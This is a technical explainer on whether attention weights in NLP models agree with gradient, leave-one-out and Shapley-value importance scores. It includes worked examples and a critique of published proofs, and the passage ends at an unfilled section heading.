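# Attention weights compared with Shapley values and other feature-importance scores in NLP models

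## What attention weights, gradients and Shapley values measure

Many neural networks for language compute attention weights while they process a text. Each token (a word or fragment of a word) receives a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights across the text add up to 1. The network uses them to average its internal representations of the tokens, so a token with a larger weight contributes more to the average. The weights are easy to display as shading over the text, and researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have often presented such displays as explanations of a model's output. Other scores are also used to explain outputs. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a token's representation changes, a leave-one-out score measures how much the output changes when the token is removed, and Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the output among the tokens.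 Researchers have disputed whether attention weights agree with these scores since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared them.

One figure in that paper shows a film review whose writer wondered after fifteen minutes whether to leave the theater or sleep, stayed to the end, and concluded "what a waste of time". A sentiment classifier gives the review a score of 0.01, where 0 means negative and 1 means positive, and the heatmap of attention weights highlights "waste". A reader might infer that this word is largely responsible for the score. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) interpreted their own plots this way in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, as showing which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word. Serrano and Smith (2019) argue in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that people assume attention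 weights identify the information that mattered because an attention layer explicitly weights its inputs.

Someone who trusts the heatmap may be trusting any of three claims. The first is that the weight on "waste" equals the word's contribution to the output, under some definition of contribution. The second, weaker claim is that the weights rank the words correctly, with "waste" ahead of "theater". The third is that the weights accurately describe how the model reached 0.01, whether or not they agree with other scores. Evidence for one claim may not support the others, because two scores can rank the words identically but differ in every value, or agree perfectly while both misdescribe the model.

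### One attention layer, or many

The classifier behind the film-review heatmap has a single attention layer. It first turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding. An encoder then converts the embeddings into context-dependent vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, known as hidden states. In most of Jain and Wallace's models the encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that passes through the text one token at a time, in both directions, and carries a running summary as it goes. A similarity function compares each hidden state with a further vector, the query (in question answering, for instance, the query represents the question), and produces a raw score $s_t$. The softmax function turns the raw scores into attention weights:

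$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(s_t)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} \exp(s_k)}$$

Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Exponentials are positive, so no weight can fall below zero, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. Only the differences between raw scores affect the weights, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same result. An attention weight is therefore a share, and it can be interpreted only relative to the other weights in the same text. Adding a token to the review would shrink every existing weight if the existing raw scores stayed the same.

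The layer then forms the weighted sum $h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, and a final layer converts that single vector into a prediction. The weights therefore apply to hidden states, which carry information about more than one word. In the translation model of Bahdanau and colleagues, each hidden state holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its own position. A large weight at the position of "waste" applies to a vector that also contains information from "what a", "of time" and, to some degree, the rest of the review.

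The transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) presented in *Attention Is All You Need*, has no recurrent encoder and relies on stacked attention layers instead. Each layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that token. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives the raw score for that pair. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with keys of dimension $d_k$, the whole operation is

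$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the softmax acts on each row separately. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the dot products from growing so large that the softmax puts nearly all its weight on one token. Each token now has its own set of weights over the sentence, so a sentence of $n$ tokens gives an $n \times n$ table where the older classifier gave a list of $n$ numbers. The original transformer also runs eight such operations side by side in every layer, each with its own learned matrices; these are its attention heads. Its encoder has six layers. For a sentence of 20 tokens that makes 48 tables with 400 weights each, or 19,200 weights in all, before one counts the decoder that writes the translation.

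Showing a transformer's attention weights as a heatmap with one shade per token requires picking a head, averaging over heads, or combining the layers by some rule. The weights leave out part of the computation. A residual connection adds each attention layer's input back to its output, so a token's representation can reach later layers without passing through any attention weight. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately.

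### Scores from gradients, local fits and removal

Importance scores start from the model's output. Let $f(x)$ be the number we want to explain, such as the model's score for the class "positive", and let $x_i$ be the input representation of token $i$.

The gradient score is the size of the derivative, $|\partial f / \partial x_i|$. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, justify it by approximating the model near the given input as a weighted sum of its inputs, with the derivatives as the weights. They drew heatmaps of the score for sentences such as "I hate the movie". An embedding has many dimensions (60 in their sentiment models), and the derivative has one entry for each, so researchers must combine the entries into one number per token, which they do in different ways. Jain and Wallace differentiate with respect to the indicator that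 switches the word on in the model's vocabulary and take the absolute value. By the chain rule, their derivative equals the dot product of the word's embedding with the gradient, so their score is close to the next one. They also hold the attention weights fixed while they differentiate, so the score leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights.

Input-times-gradient multiplies the derivative by the input, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$, and sums over the dimensions of the embedding. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, explain its appeal by analogy with linear models, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by the feature's value to see what the feature added to the prediction. But a derivative describes the model only near the input, where the function may be flat. The paper's example is $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, which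 rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so input-times-gradient is also zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients is their remedy. It accumulates the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

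In the example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. In general the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For text they suggest the zero embedding as the baseline, and 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough to approximate the integral. The scores depend on the baseline. For a model that multiplies two features, $f = x_1 x_2$, at the input $(1,1)$, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives scores of ½ and ½ from the baseline $(0,0)$ but 0 and 1 from the baseline $(1,0)$. Both results are correct because they compare the input with different baselines.

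LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many versions of the text with random words missing, so it needs no derivatives. It then fits a linear model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the outputs, where $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if absent. The fit gives more weight to versions closer to the original text. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the score of word $i$.

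The simplest score, leave-one-out, is $f(x) - f(x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ is the input without token $i$. Jain and Wallace use an unsigned version, the total variation distance between the model's output probabilities with and without the token, which is half the sum of the absolute differences across the classes. Any such score needs a removal rule, because "without token $i$" can mean that the token is deleted, masked by a placeholder, set to a zero vector or replaced by a random word, and the model may respond differently to each. Redundancy is a separate problem. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, imagine two representations that play the same critical role in a prediction, where either one would suffice. Removing one changes nothing because the other remains, so both score zero.

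### The Shapley value

The leave-one-out score tests a token only against the otherwise complete text, whereas the Shapley value tests it against every subset of the other tokens. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earn together when some contribute more than others. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's version for NLP, the players are tokens (or embeddings, or neurons), and a coalition is any subset of them that stays in the input while a neutral stand-in, such as a zero embedding, replaces the rest. A payoff function $v$ assigns a number to every coalition, such as the model's confidence in a class, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ for the empty coalition.

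Suppose the tokens enter the text one at a time, in some order, and someone records how much the payoff changes at each entry. The Shapley value of token $i$ is the average of its changes over all $n!$ orders. Writing $P_i^R$ for the set of tokens that precede $i$ in the order $R$:

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\Big]$$

Many orders place the same set $S$ ahead of token $i$. The members of $S$ can arrive in $|S|!$ ways and the tokens after $i$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways, so grouping the orders by $S$ gives an equivalent sum over subsets, in which $N$ is the set of all tokens:

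$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

The leave-one-out score is one term of this sum, the one where $i$ enters last, and its weight is $1/n$.

Much of the appeal of Shapley values comes from four properties. Efficiency means that the values add up to the payoff of the full text, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$. Symmetry means that two tokens get equal values if they change the payoff equally in every coalition. The null player property means that a token gets zero if it changes nothing in any coalition. Additivity means that if two payoff functions over the same tokens are added together, a token's value under the sum is the sum of its values under each. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the payoff has all four properties.

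The two-word text "not bad", a phrase of the kind Li and colleagues used to study negation, illustrates the calculation. In this invented example, the payoff is positive when the model leans towards "positive" and negative when it leans towards "negative". The payoff is 0 for no tokens, −0.1 for "not" alone, −0.6 for "bad" alone and 0.4 for the two together. The tokens can be added in two orders.

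| Order of entry | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| "bad", then "not" | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | −0.05 |

The two values sum to 0.4, as efficiency requires.

The four properties give the same numbers without any averaging, by the method used in the uniqueness proof. The payoff can be split into three simpler games: −0.1 whenever "not" is present, −0.6 whenever "bad" is present, and 1.1 only when both are, since −0.1 − 0.6 + 1.1 = 0.4. In the first game "bad" is a null player, so "not" gets the whole −0.1. In the second, "bad" gets the whole −0.6 for the same reason. In the third, symmetry gives each word 0.55. Additivity then gives −0.1 + 0.55 = 0.45 for "not" and −0.6 + 0.55 = −0.05 for "bad". The 1.1 is split equally because nothing in the payoffs distinguishes the two words' roles in that game, though a linguist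 might object that "not" does the reversing and "bad" merely undergoes it. A rule that favoured "not" would have to give up symmetry.

Leave-one-out gives different scores. Removing "not" lowers the payoff from 0.4 to −0.6, so its score is 1.0. Removing "bad" lowers it from 0.4 to −0.1, so its score is 0.5. The scores add up to 1.5, far above the payoff of 0.4, because each includes the full 1.1 that arises only when both words are present. Both methods rank "not" as more important, but "bad" supports the positive reading under leave-one-out and slightly opposes it under Shapley values. Neither sign is wrong, because "bad" is an insult on its own but helps form a compliment after "not".

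No set of attention weights could reproduce the Shapley values here, because one of those values is negative. Dividing the Shapley values by 0.4 makes them sum to 1, but they become 1.125 and −0.125, and attention weights must lie between 0 and 1. Attention weights are also not specific to a class. A classifier with a single attention layer and five classes uses one list of weights for all five class scores, whereas each class score defines its own payoff function and its own Shapley values. If the payoff for "not bad" measured negativity instead, the Shapley values would become −0.45 and 0.05, but the attention weights would stay the same. A large weight on "waste" doesn't show whether the word pushed the review towards 0 or towards 1. Comparisons of attention weights with importance scores therefore usually discard the sign of the score, and with it the difference between evidence for a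 prediction and evidence against it.

### Estimating Shapley values

An exact Shapley value requires the payoff of every subset of tokens, because each payoff has a weight above zero in the formula. A text of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ subsets. In Jain and Wallace's version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short film-review sentences, the average length is 19 tokens, and a sentence of that length requires 524,288 payoffs. Their full-length IMDB reviews average 179 tokens, and a review of that length requires about $8 \times 10^{53}$. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 features.

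Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of token orders instead of all of them. For each sampled order, it adds the tokens one by one and records how much each changes the payoff, which takes about $n$ model runs for a text of $n$ tokens. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. Estimates from small samples can be far off. For "not bad", a single order would give "not" a value of −0.1 or 1.0, while its Shapley value is 0.45. Sampling two hundred orders for an average IMDB review would take about 36,000 model runs.

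KernelSHAP turns the task into a regression. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME's linear model has the right form for Shapley values but that its default weighting of the altered texts, a heuristic choice, does not produce them. They derived the weighting that does. A version of the text that keeps $s$ of the $n$ tokens gets the weight

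$$\pi(s) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\,(n-s)}$$

which favours texts that are nearly empty or nearly complete. For the empty and the full text the formula divides by zero, and the infinite weight means that the linear model has to match the payoff exactly at both ends. With "not bad" this fixes $\phi_0 = 0$ and $\phi_{\text{not}} + \phi_{\text{bad}} = 0.4$. The two one-word texts have equal weight, so what remains is to minimise $(-0.1 - \phi_{\text{not}})^2 + (-0.6 - \phi_{\text{bad}})^2$ under that constraint, and the solution is again 0.45 and −0.05. For longer texts KernelSHAP runs the regression on a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer model runs than permutation sampling for similar accuracy, since every run informs the estimates for all tokens at once.

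Both methods approximate the Shapley values of a given payoff function, but neither helps to choose that function. The payoff function depends on how absent tokens are represented, and there is more than one defensible way to represent them, so the same model and text can have several different sets of Shapley values.

### Comparing rankings, and what a comparison can establish

Attention weights and importance scores have different scales, so studies often compare how they rank the tokens. The usual statistic is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs of tokens. A pair is concordant if both scores rank the same token higher and discordant if they rank different tokens higher. Without ties, tau is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs.

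Suppose the words "what", "awful" and "waste" have attention weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and importance scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. Both lists rank "awful" and "waste" above "what", but they disagree on the order of "awful" and "waste". Tau is the share of pairs on which the lists agree minus the share on which they disagree, which here is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and equal numbers of agreements and disagreements give 0. A tau of 0.4 means the lists agree on 70 per cent of pairs and disagree on 30 per cent. Tau depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if "awful" had scored 0.51 instead of 0.7. It can change if signs are ignored, because a word with a strongly negative score comes last in a signed ranking but may come first in a ranking by absolute value.

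A high tau would show that two scores rank the words similarly, but not that either ranking is correct, because there is no independent record of which words the model used. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not enough to interpret a neural model. They compare attention with these scores because each has a known meaning. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the input, and a leave-one-out score is the effect of deleting a specific word.

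Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. Sarpong and Commey, who credit the distinction to the NLP researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, note that work on language models often conflates the two. In the film review, most people asked to underline the evidence for a negative verdict would underline "waste", so a heatmap that highlights "waste" looks right. It would look just as right if the classifier had learned that reviews mentioning "5 years old" tend to be negative and had relied on that phrase instead. Agreement with human annotators measures plausibility, so an unfaithful explanation can score perfectly on it. A faithful explanation of a model that relies on an accidental pattern in its training data will look wrong to human readers.

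## The proof that attention weights are not Shapley values, and what it assumes

In 2021, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked whether the guarantees that come with Shapley values, such as the null player property, extend to the scores NLP researchers already use. They offered a proof that, outside a degenerate case, no choice of players and payoff turns attention weights into Shapley values, and they reached the same conclusion about leave-one-out scores. A proof was needed because rank correlations can't settle whether attention weights equal Shapley values.

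Both conclusions are too strong, because for any list of scores there is a payoff function whose Shapley values are exactly those scores. A few lines of arithmetic confirm this. The proofs establish a narrower result about one particular payoff function.

### From efficiency to total attention

According to Proposition 1, if one player receives more attention than another, no game (a set of players $N$ and a payoff function $v$) has the attention weights as its Shapley values. The proof starts by assuming that such a game exists.

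In a transformer, many tokens attend to the same token, but a player has only one Shapley value. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore add up the attention that each player receives. If $a_{j,i}$ is the weight that player $j$ gives to player $i$, the supposed Shapley value of player $i$ is $\phi_i = \sum_j a_{j,i}$. Efficiency requires these values to sum to $v(N)$, the payoff of the full set, so $v(N)$ must equal the sum of all the attention weights. They infer that total attention is the only payoff function that could work, and they use it for every coalition, not only the full set.

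An invented table of weights for three tokens shows what happens next.

| Attention from | to "what" | to "awful" | to "waste" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "what" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "awful" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "waste" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total received | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Each row sums to 1, so the full set has a payoff of 3. When "waste" is removed, the proof redistributes the attention that the other two tokens gave it. The weights of "what" become 0.4 and 0.6, and those of "awful" become 0.25 and 0.75. Both rows still sum to 1, so the payoff is now 2. Under this rule, a coalition's payoff is the number of its members that attend to something (within a constant, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky put it).

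The proof then divides the players into two cases. A player that attends to others adds its own row to every coalition it joins, which raises the coalition's value by 1, so its Shapley value is 1. All three tokens in the table therefore have a Shapley value of 1, which contradicts the totals of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8. The only exception is the degenerate case in which every token receives exactly 1 in total.

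A player that attends to nothing, such as an input embedding at the bottom of the network, falls under the second case. Removing it doesn't change the payoff, because the other players receive its share of attention. Its Shapley value should therefore be 0, but at least one input embedding must receive attention.

This second case has a small gap, because the other players can absorb the share only if some of them are present. Suppose a single query gives weights of 0.3 and 0.7 to two tokens, and a coalition has a payoff of 1 if it contains the query and at least one token, and 0 otherwise. A token that joins the query when the other token is absent raises the payoff from 0 to 1, so the tokens' Shapley values aren't 0. They are 1/6 each, and the query's is 2/3. The conclusion still holds, because either token would receive all of the query's attention if the other left. The two tokens are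 therefore interchangeable in this game and by symmetry must have equal Shapley values, but their attention weights differ.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that attention rollout fails for the same reason. This score, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, combines layers by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, so that the result covers every indirect route from one token to another. The product of two matrices whose rows sum to 1 also has rows that sum to 1. If a second layer had the same weights as the table above, rollout would give the three tokens totals of 0.34, 0.72 and 1.94, which again sum to 3. The renormalised payoff would again give each token 1.

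### Every list of scores belongs to some game

Efficiency constrains the payoff function only for the full set of tokens. With three tokens, the argument from efficiency fixes the payoff of one of the seven non-empty coalitions. The proof sets the other six by renormalising the weights, but the definition of a game does not require this.

Another way to fill them in is to freeze the weights as they were in the full text and pay each coalition the attention its members received there. If $c_i$ is the total that token $i$ received, the payoff is

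$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

The two payoff functions agree on the full set and almost nowhere else.

| Coalition | Payoff with renormalised weights | Payoff with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| "what" | 1 | 0.4 |
| "awful" | 1 | 0.8 |
| "waste" | 1 | 1.8 |
| "what", "awful" | 2 | 1.2 |
| "what", "waste" | 2 | 2.2 |
| "awful", "waste" | 2 | 2.6 |
| all three | 3 | 3.0 |

In the last column, "waste" adds 1.8 to the empty coalition, 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8 to "what", 2.6 − 0.8 = 1.8 to "awful" and 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8 to the two together. It adds 1.8 in every order of entry, so its average contribution equals the attention it received. The same is true of the other two tokens, so the attention totals are the Shapley values of this game, even though the tokens receive unequal attention.

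The calculation works for any number of tokens. For every coalition $S$ without token $i$, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = c_i$, so the average of these differences, which is the Shapley value of token $i$, is also $c_i$. This is true wherever the numbers $c_i$ come from, so rollout totals and the words' letter counts are each the Shapley values of a game of this kind.

Game theorists call a game additive, or inessential, when each coalition earns the sum of what its members earn alone. They have long known that each player's Shapley value in such a game is what that player earns alone, and Béal, Manea and colleagues (2018) list this among the value's standard properties in *Games with Identical Shapley Values*. Within NLP, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) deliberately constructed an additive game in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. They computed a score for each token from the attention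 weights, defined a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' scores, and observed that the result "trivially qualifies as a Shapley value".

Games other than the additive one also have the required values. The search for all games that share a given list of Shapley values goes back to Kleinberg and Weiss's *Equivalent N-Person Games and the Null Space of the Shapley Value* (1985). For $n$ players, those games form a family with $2^n - n - 1$ free parameters, which is 4 for three tokens and 524,268 for a sentence of 19. For example, adding 5 to the payoff of every coalition that contains exactly one of "awful" and "waste" gives another game in the family. Whichever of the two enters first gains 5, and the other loses 5. Each enters first in half of the orders, so the changes cancel and all three Shapley values stay the same.

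### What the properties guarantee

The existence of a game whose Shapley values equal the attention weights does little to support attention as an explanation. Shapley's uniqueness theorem, as Sarpong and Commey state it, takes the payoff function as given, so what the four properties guarantee is limited by the choice of payoff function.

In the game with frozen weights, the null player property guarantees that a token with no attention has a score of zero, but only because the score is the attention. It doesn't follow that the token had no effect on the prediction, which is what someone reading a heatmap would want to know. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that critics had faulted attention for allowing several sets of weights with the same outcome, whereas the Shapley values of a given input and payoff are unique. This uniqueness is just as trivial, because different attention weights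 would define a different additive game with its own unique Shapley values.

The renormalised payoff is arguably more natural, because softmax does redistribute a token's weight when the token is removed and the other raw scores stay the same. But this payoff only counts tokens. In a layer where every token attends, it gives each token a value of 1, whatever the text says and whether or not the model is trained. Proposition 1 correctly shows that attention weights do not match these values, but a heatmap that did match them would shade every word the same, so the mismatch is not evidence that attention misrepresents the model.

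### Leave-one-out and the orders in which a token enters last

Proposition 3 makes the corresponding claim about leave-one-out scores, and its proof splits the orders of entry into two groups. In a share $1/n$ of them token $i$ enters last and contributes its leave-one-out score $L_i$. Let $E_i$ be its average contribution in the orders where it enters earlier. Then

$$\phi_i = \frac{n-1}{n}\,E_i + \frac{1}{n}\,L_i$$

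Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that the token changes the payoff of at least one coalition smaller than the full set of other tokens. They therefore take the first term to be non-zero and conclude that the Shapley value can't equal $L_i$.

A non-zero first term doesn't prove a difference. The formula gives $\phi_i = L_i$ exactly when $E_i = L_i$, and in an additive game both are $c_i$. The token "waste" enters last in two of six orders, which contribute 1.8/3 = 0.6 to its Shapley value. The other four contribute 1.2. The total is 1.8, which is also its leave-one-out score in that game. (The assumption doesn't ensure a non-zero first term either, since positive and negative changes can cancel.)

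Work on valuing training data, where the players are training examples, generalises the comparison. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes a family of scores known as semivalues. A semivalue takes a player's average contribution to coalitions of each size, then computes a weighted average across the sizes. The Shapley value gives each of the $n$ sizes a weight of $1/n$, and leave-one-out gives all the weight to the largest size, $n-1$. The Banzhaf value, which *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) includes in its comparison, weights every subset equally and so gives the most weight to the middle sizes. In an additive game, player $i$'s average contribution is $c_i$ at every size, and the weights sum to 1, so all these scores equal $c_i$.

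Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014) note in *Veto players, the kernel of the Shapley value and its characterization* that every marginal contribution in an inessential game equals the player's stand-alone payoff. Any rule that averages marginal contributions therefore returns those payoffs.

Proposition 3 is a good guide to what happens when tokens interact. In the "not bad" example, the leave-one-out score of "not" was more than twice its Shapley value. Redundancy makes the leave-one-out score lower than the Shapley value. When either of two representations is enough for a payoff of 1, each has a leave-one-out score of 0 but a Shapley value of 0.5, because it enters first in half of the orders.

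Shapley values and leave-one-out scores can still be equal when tokens interact. Suppose three interchangeable tokens have a payoff of 0 for any one alone, 2 for any pair and 3 for all of them. The tokens interact, since a pair has a positive payoff but each token alone has none. In every order, the successive contributions are 0, 2 and 1, so each token's Shapley value is their average, 1. Its leave-one-out score is also 1, because removing it lowers the payoff from 3 to 2. The two scores usually differ in games with interactions, but whether they differ for a particular text depends on the payoffs.

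### Fixing the payoff as the model's output

Because some game always has the attention weights as its Shapley values, the useful question is whether the weights equal, or at least resemble, the Shapley values of the model's own output. A coalition's payoff is then the model's output when only those tokens remain, and the additive formula gives that payoff only if the model happens to behave additively. The model doesn't do so for "not bad", where the Shapley value of "bad" is negative and so can't match any attention weight, since those are never negative.

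Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, computed Shapley values for both kinds of payoff, which makes the difference visible in trained models. They used versions of BERT, a transformer encoder, that their developers had fine-tuned to classify film reviews and news articles. For the output payoff they replaced absent tokens with a mask token and took the model's prediction for a class $k$:

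$$v(S) = f_k(x_S)$$

Eggen and colleagues choose to set $v(\emptyset) = 0$, although a classifier also makes a prediction for a fully masked text. Taken literally, their definition credits that prediction to whichever token is added first, which raises every Shapley value by $f_k(x_\emptyset)/n$. Subtracting the prediction for the masked text from every payoff would remove the shift.

To avoid running the model on every coalition, Eggen and colleagues looked for cheaper payoffs built from attention weights, which one run supplies. The simplest uses BERT's classification token, an extra token whose final representation the classifier reads. They averaged the attention matrices over all layers and heads and defined the payoff of a coalition as the attention that the classification token gives to its members:

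$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} A_{\text{CLS},i}$$

This game is additive. A second version of the payoff multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, with negative gradients set to zero, before averaging. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that a pure sum makes the Shapley values "merely a scaled version" of the numbers being summed. The scale factor is 1, because each player's marginal contribution is the same for every coalition and the weights in the Shapley formula sum to 1. Without gradients, their Shapley values are therefore the averaged attention weights. They also repeat Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's result that attention weights "provably cannot be Shapley values".

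Comprehensiveness, one of the measures reported, is higher when masking a method's top-ranked tokens lowers the model's prediction more. On sentences of at most 15 tokens, which were short enough to compute exact Shapley values of the output, a random ranking scored 0.074, the attention payoff 0.132, the attention payoff with gradients 0.209, and the output payoff 0.215. The difference between the last two is well within the margin of error. The Shapley formula returns its inputs unchanged for both attention-based payoffs, so 0.132 is the score of plain averaged attention, and the improvement to 0.209 must come from the gradients rather than from game theory.

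Their other payoffs do involve interaction. One pays a coalition for the attention its members give each other, in both directions, and pays a lone token its attention to itself. Here $M_{ij}$ is the entry for token $i$ attending to token $j$, with or without gradients, and $m_{ij} = M_{ij} + M_{ji}$ is the amount a pair adds. The formula that Eggen and colleagues derive for $N$ tokens simplifies to

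$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij} + \frac{M_{ii}}{N} - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{j \neq i} M_{jj}$$

The formula splits each pair's amount equally between its two tokens, and the remaining terms correct for the special treatment of lone tokens. For the invented table, it gives 0.40 for "what", 0.55 for "awful" and 0.85 for "waste". The same attention weights have now produced three sets of Shapley values: these, the attention totals of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8, and 1 for every token.

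Another payoff uses the larger of the two entries for each pair instead of their sum. The same derivation works with $m_{ij} = \max(M_{ij}, M_{ji})$, because the maximum is taken within each pair and is fixed before any coalition forms. For the invented table, it gives 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70. Eggen and colleagues, however, write that the maximum rules out a similar shortcut because it is non-linear. They treated the exact calculation as infeasible on their larger datasets and sampled 100 coalitions per text instead. On IMDb reviews, the randomly sampled version without gradients scored 0.056 for comprehensiveness, not far above the 0.039 of a random ranking. Some of that weakness may be sampling error that the formula would have avoided.

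Making the game more cooperative didn't help. On the same reviews, the payoff for mutual attention, calculated exactly, scored 0.106 without gradients and 0.125 with them, compared with 0.133 and 0.236 for the additive payoffs. The classifier makes its prediction from the classification token, so attention between ordinary tokens may be a poor guide to that prediction, and Shapley values can't correct a payoff that measures the wrong thing.

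Eggen and colleagues say that the attention-based games are stand-ins whose values describe the model only as far as the payoff does. They found that a token's value in these games need not match its value in the output game, and they suspect the difference comes from assuming that attention carries most of the relevant information. In one of their examples, the sentence "rarely has so much money delivered so little entertainment" is labeled negative. The attention payoff with gradients ranks "little" and "so" highest, while SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values of the output, selects "little" and "money".

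## How attention and importance separate inside a single attention layer

When the payoff is the model's output, a single attention layer is enough to separate attention weights from importance scores. Suppose the layer gives token $i$ the weight $a_i$ and averages the value vectors $v_i$ with these weights. A linear readout $w$ then turns the average into the output $F$. Because the readout is linear, applying it to each value vector before averaging gives the same result:

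$$F = w^\top \sum_i a_i v_i = \sum_i a_i u_i, \qquad u_i = w^\top v_i$$

The number $u_i$ is token $i$'s readout. It is also the output for a text that contains only token $i$, since that token would receive all the attention. If the attention weights stay fixed, token $i$ contributes $a_i u_i$ to the output. The attention weight $a_i$ carries no information about the size or sign of $u_i$.

Deleting a token has a further effect, because the softmax shares its attention among the tokens that remain. If their raw scores and value vectors stay the same, the payoff of a coalition $S$ is

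$$F(S) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i u_i}{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}$$

(With a recurrent encoder, a deletion would also change the neighbouring tokens' vectors.) The leave-one-out score follows from this formula:

$$F - F(N \setminus \{i\}) = \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(u_i - F)$$

A deletion therefore lowers the output if the token's readout is above the current average, and raises it if the readout is below.

### A three-token example

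An invented text has the tokens "film", "superb" and "awful", with attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and readouts of 0.1, 2.0 and −3.0. The output is 0.06 + 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.36. A token's payoff on its own is its readout. The pairs have payoffs of 0.733 for "film" and "superb", −0.343 for "film" and "awful", and 0.75 for "superb" and "awful". The empty coalition has a payoff of 0.

| | "film" | "superb" | "awful" |
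|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Readout | 0.1 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Contribution with attention fixed | 0.06 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| Shapley value | 0.135 | 1.632 | −1.407 |
| Leave-one-out score | −0.39 | 0.70 | −0.37 |

With attention fixed, the game is additive, so the contributions in the third row are its Shapley values. The fourth row gives the Shapley values for the game in which the softmax renormalises. In that game, "film" adds 0.1 when it enters first. When it joins only "superb", it lowers the payoff from 2.0 to 0.733, and when it joins only "awful", it raises the payoff from −3.0 to −0.343. When it enters last, it lowers the payoff from 0.75 to 0.36. Its average contribution over the six orders is 0.135. The word has almost no sentiment of its own, but it takes attention away from words that do, and the effect depends on which of them are present.

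Attention ranks "film" first and "awful" last. By absolute value, the fixed-attention contributions and the Shapley values both rank "superb" first and "film" last, so each has a Kendall's tau of −0.33 with attention. The leave-one-out scores rank "film" second, for a tau of 0.33. Ranking by signed value instead changes tau to 0.33 for the fixed-attention contributions and Shapley values, and to −0.33 for the leave-one-out scores.

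The payoff of 0 for the empty coalition is a choice, because a softmax over no tokens is undefined. Raising this payoff by $c$ lowers each Shapley value by $c/3$, since each token enters first in a third of the orders. When $c$ exceeds about 0.34, "awful" has a larger Shapley value than "superb" in absolute terms, but the attention weights, fixed-attention contributions and leave-one-out scores stay the same.

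### When attention would rank the tokens correctly

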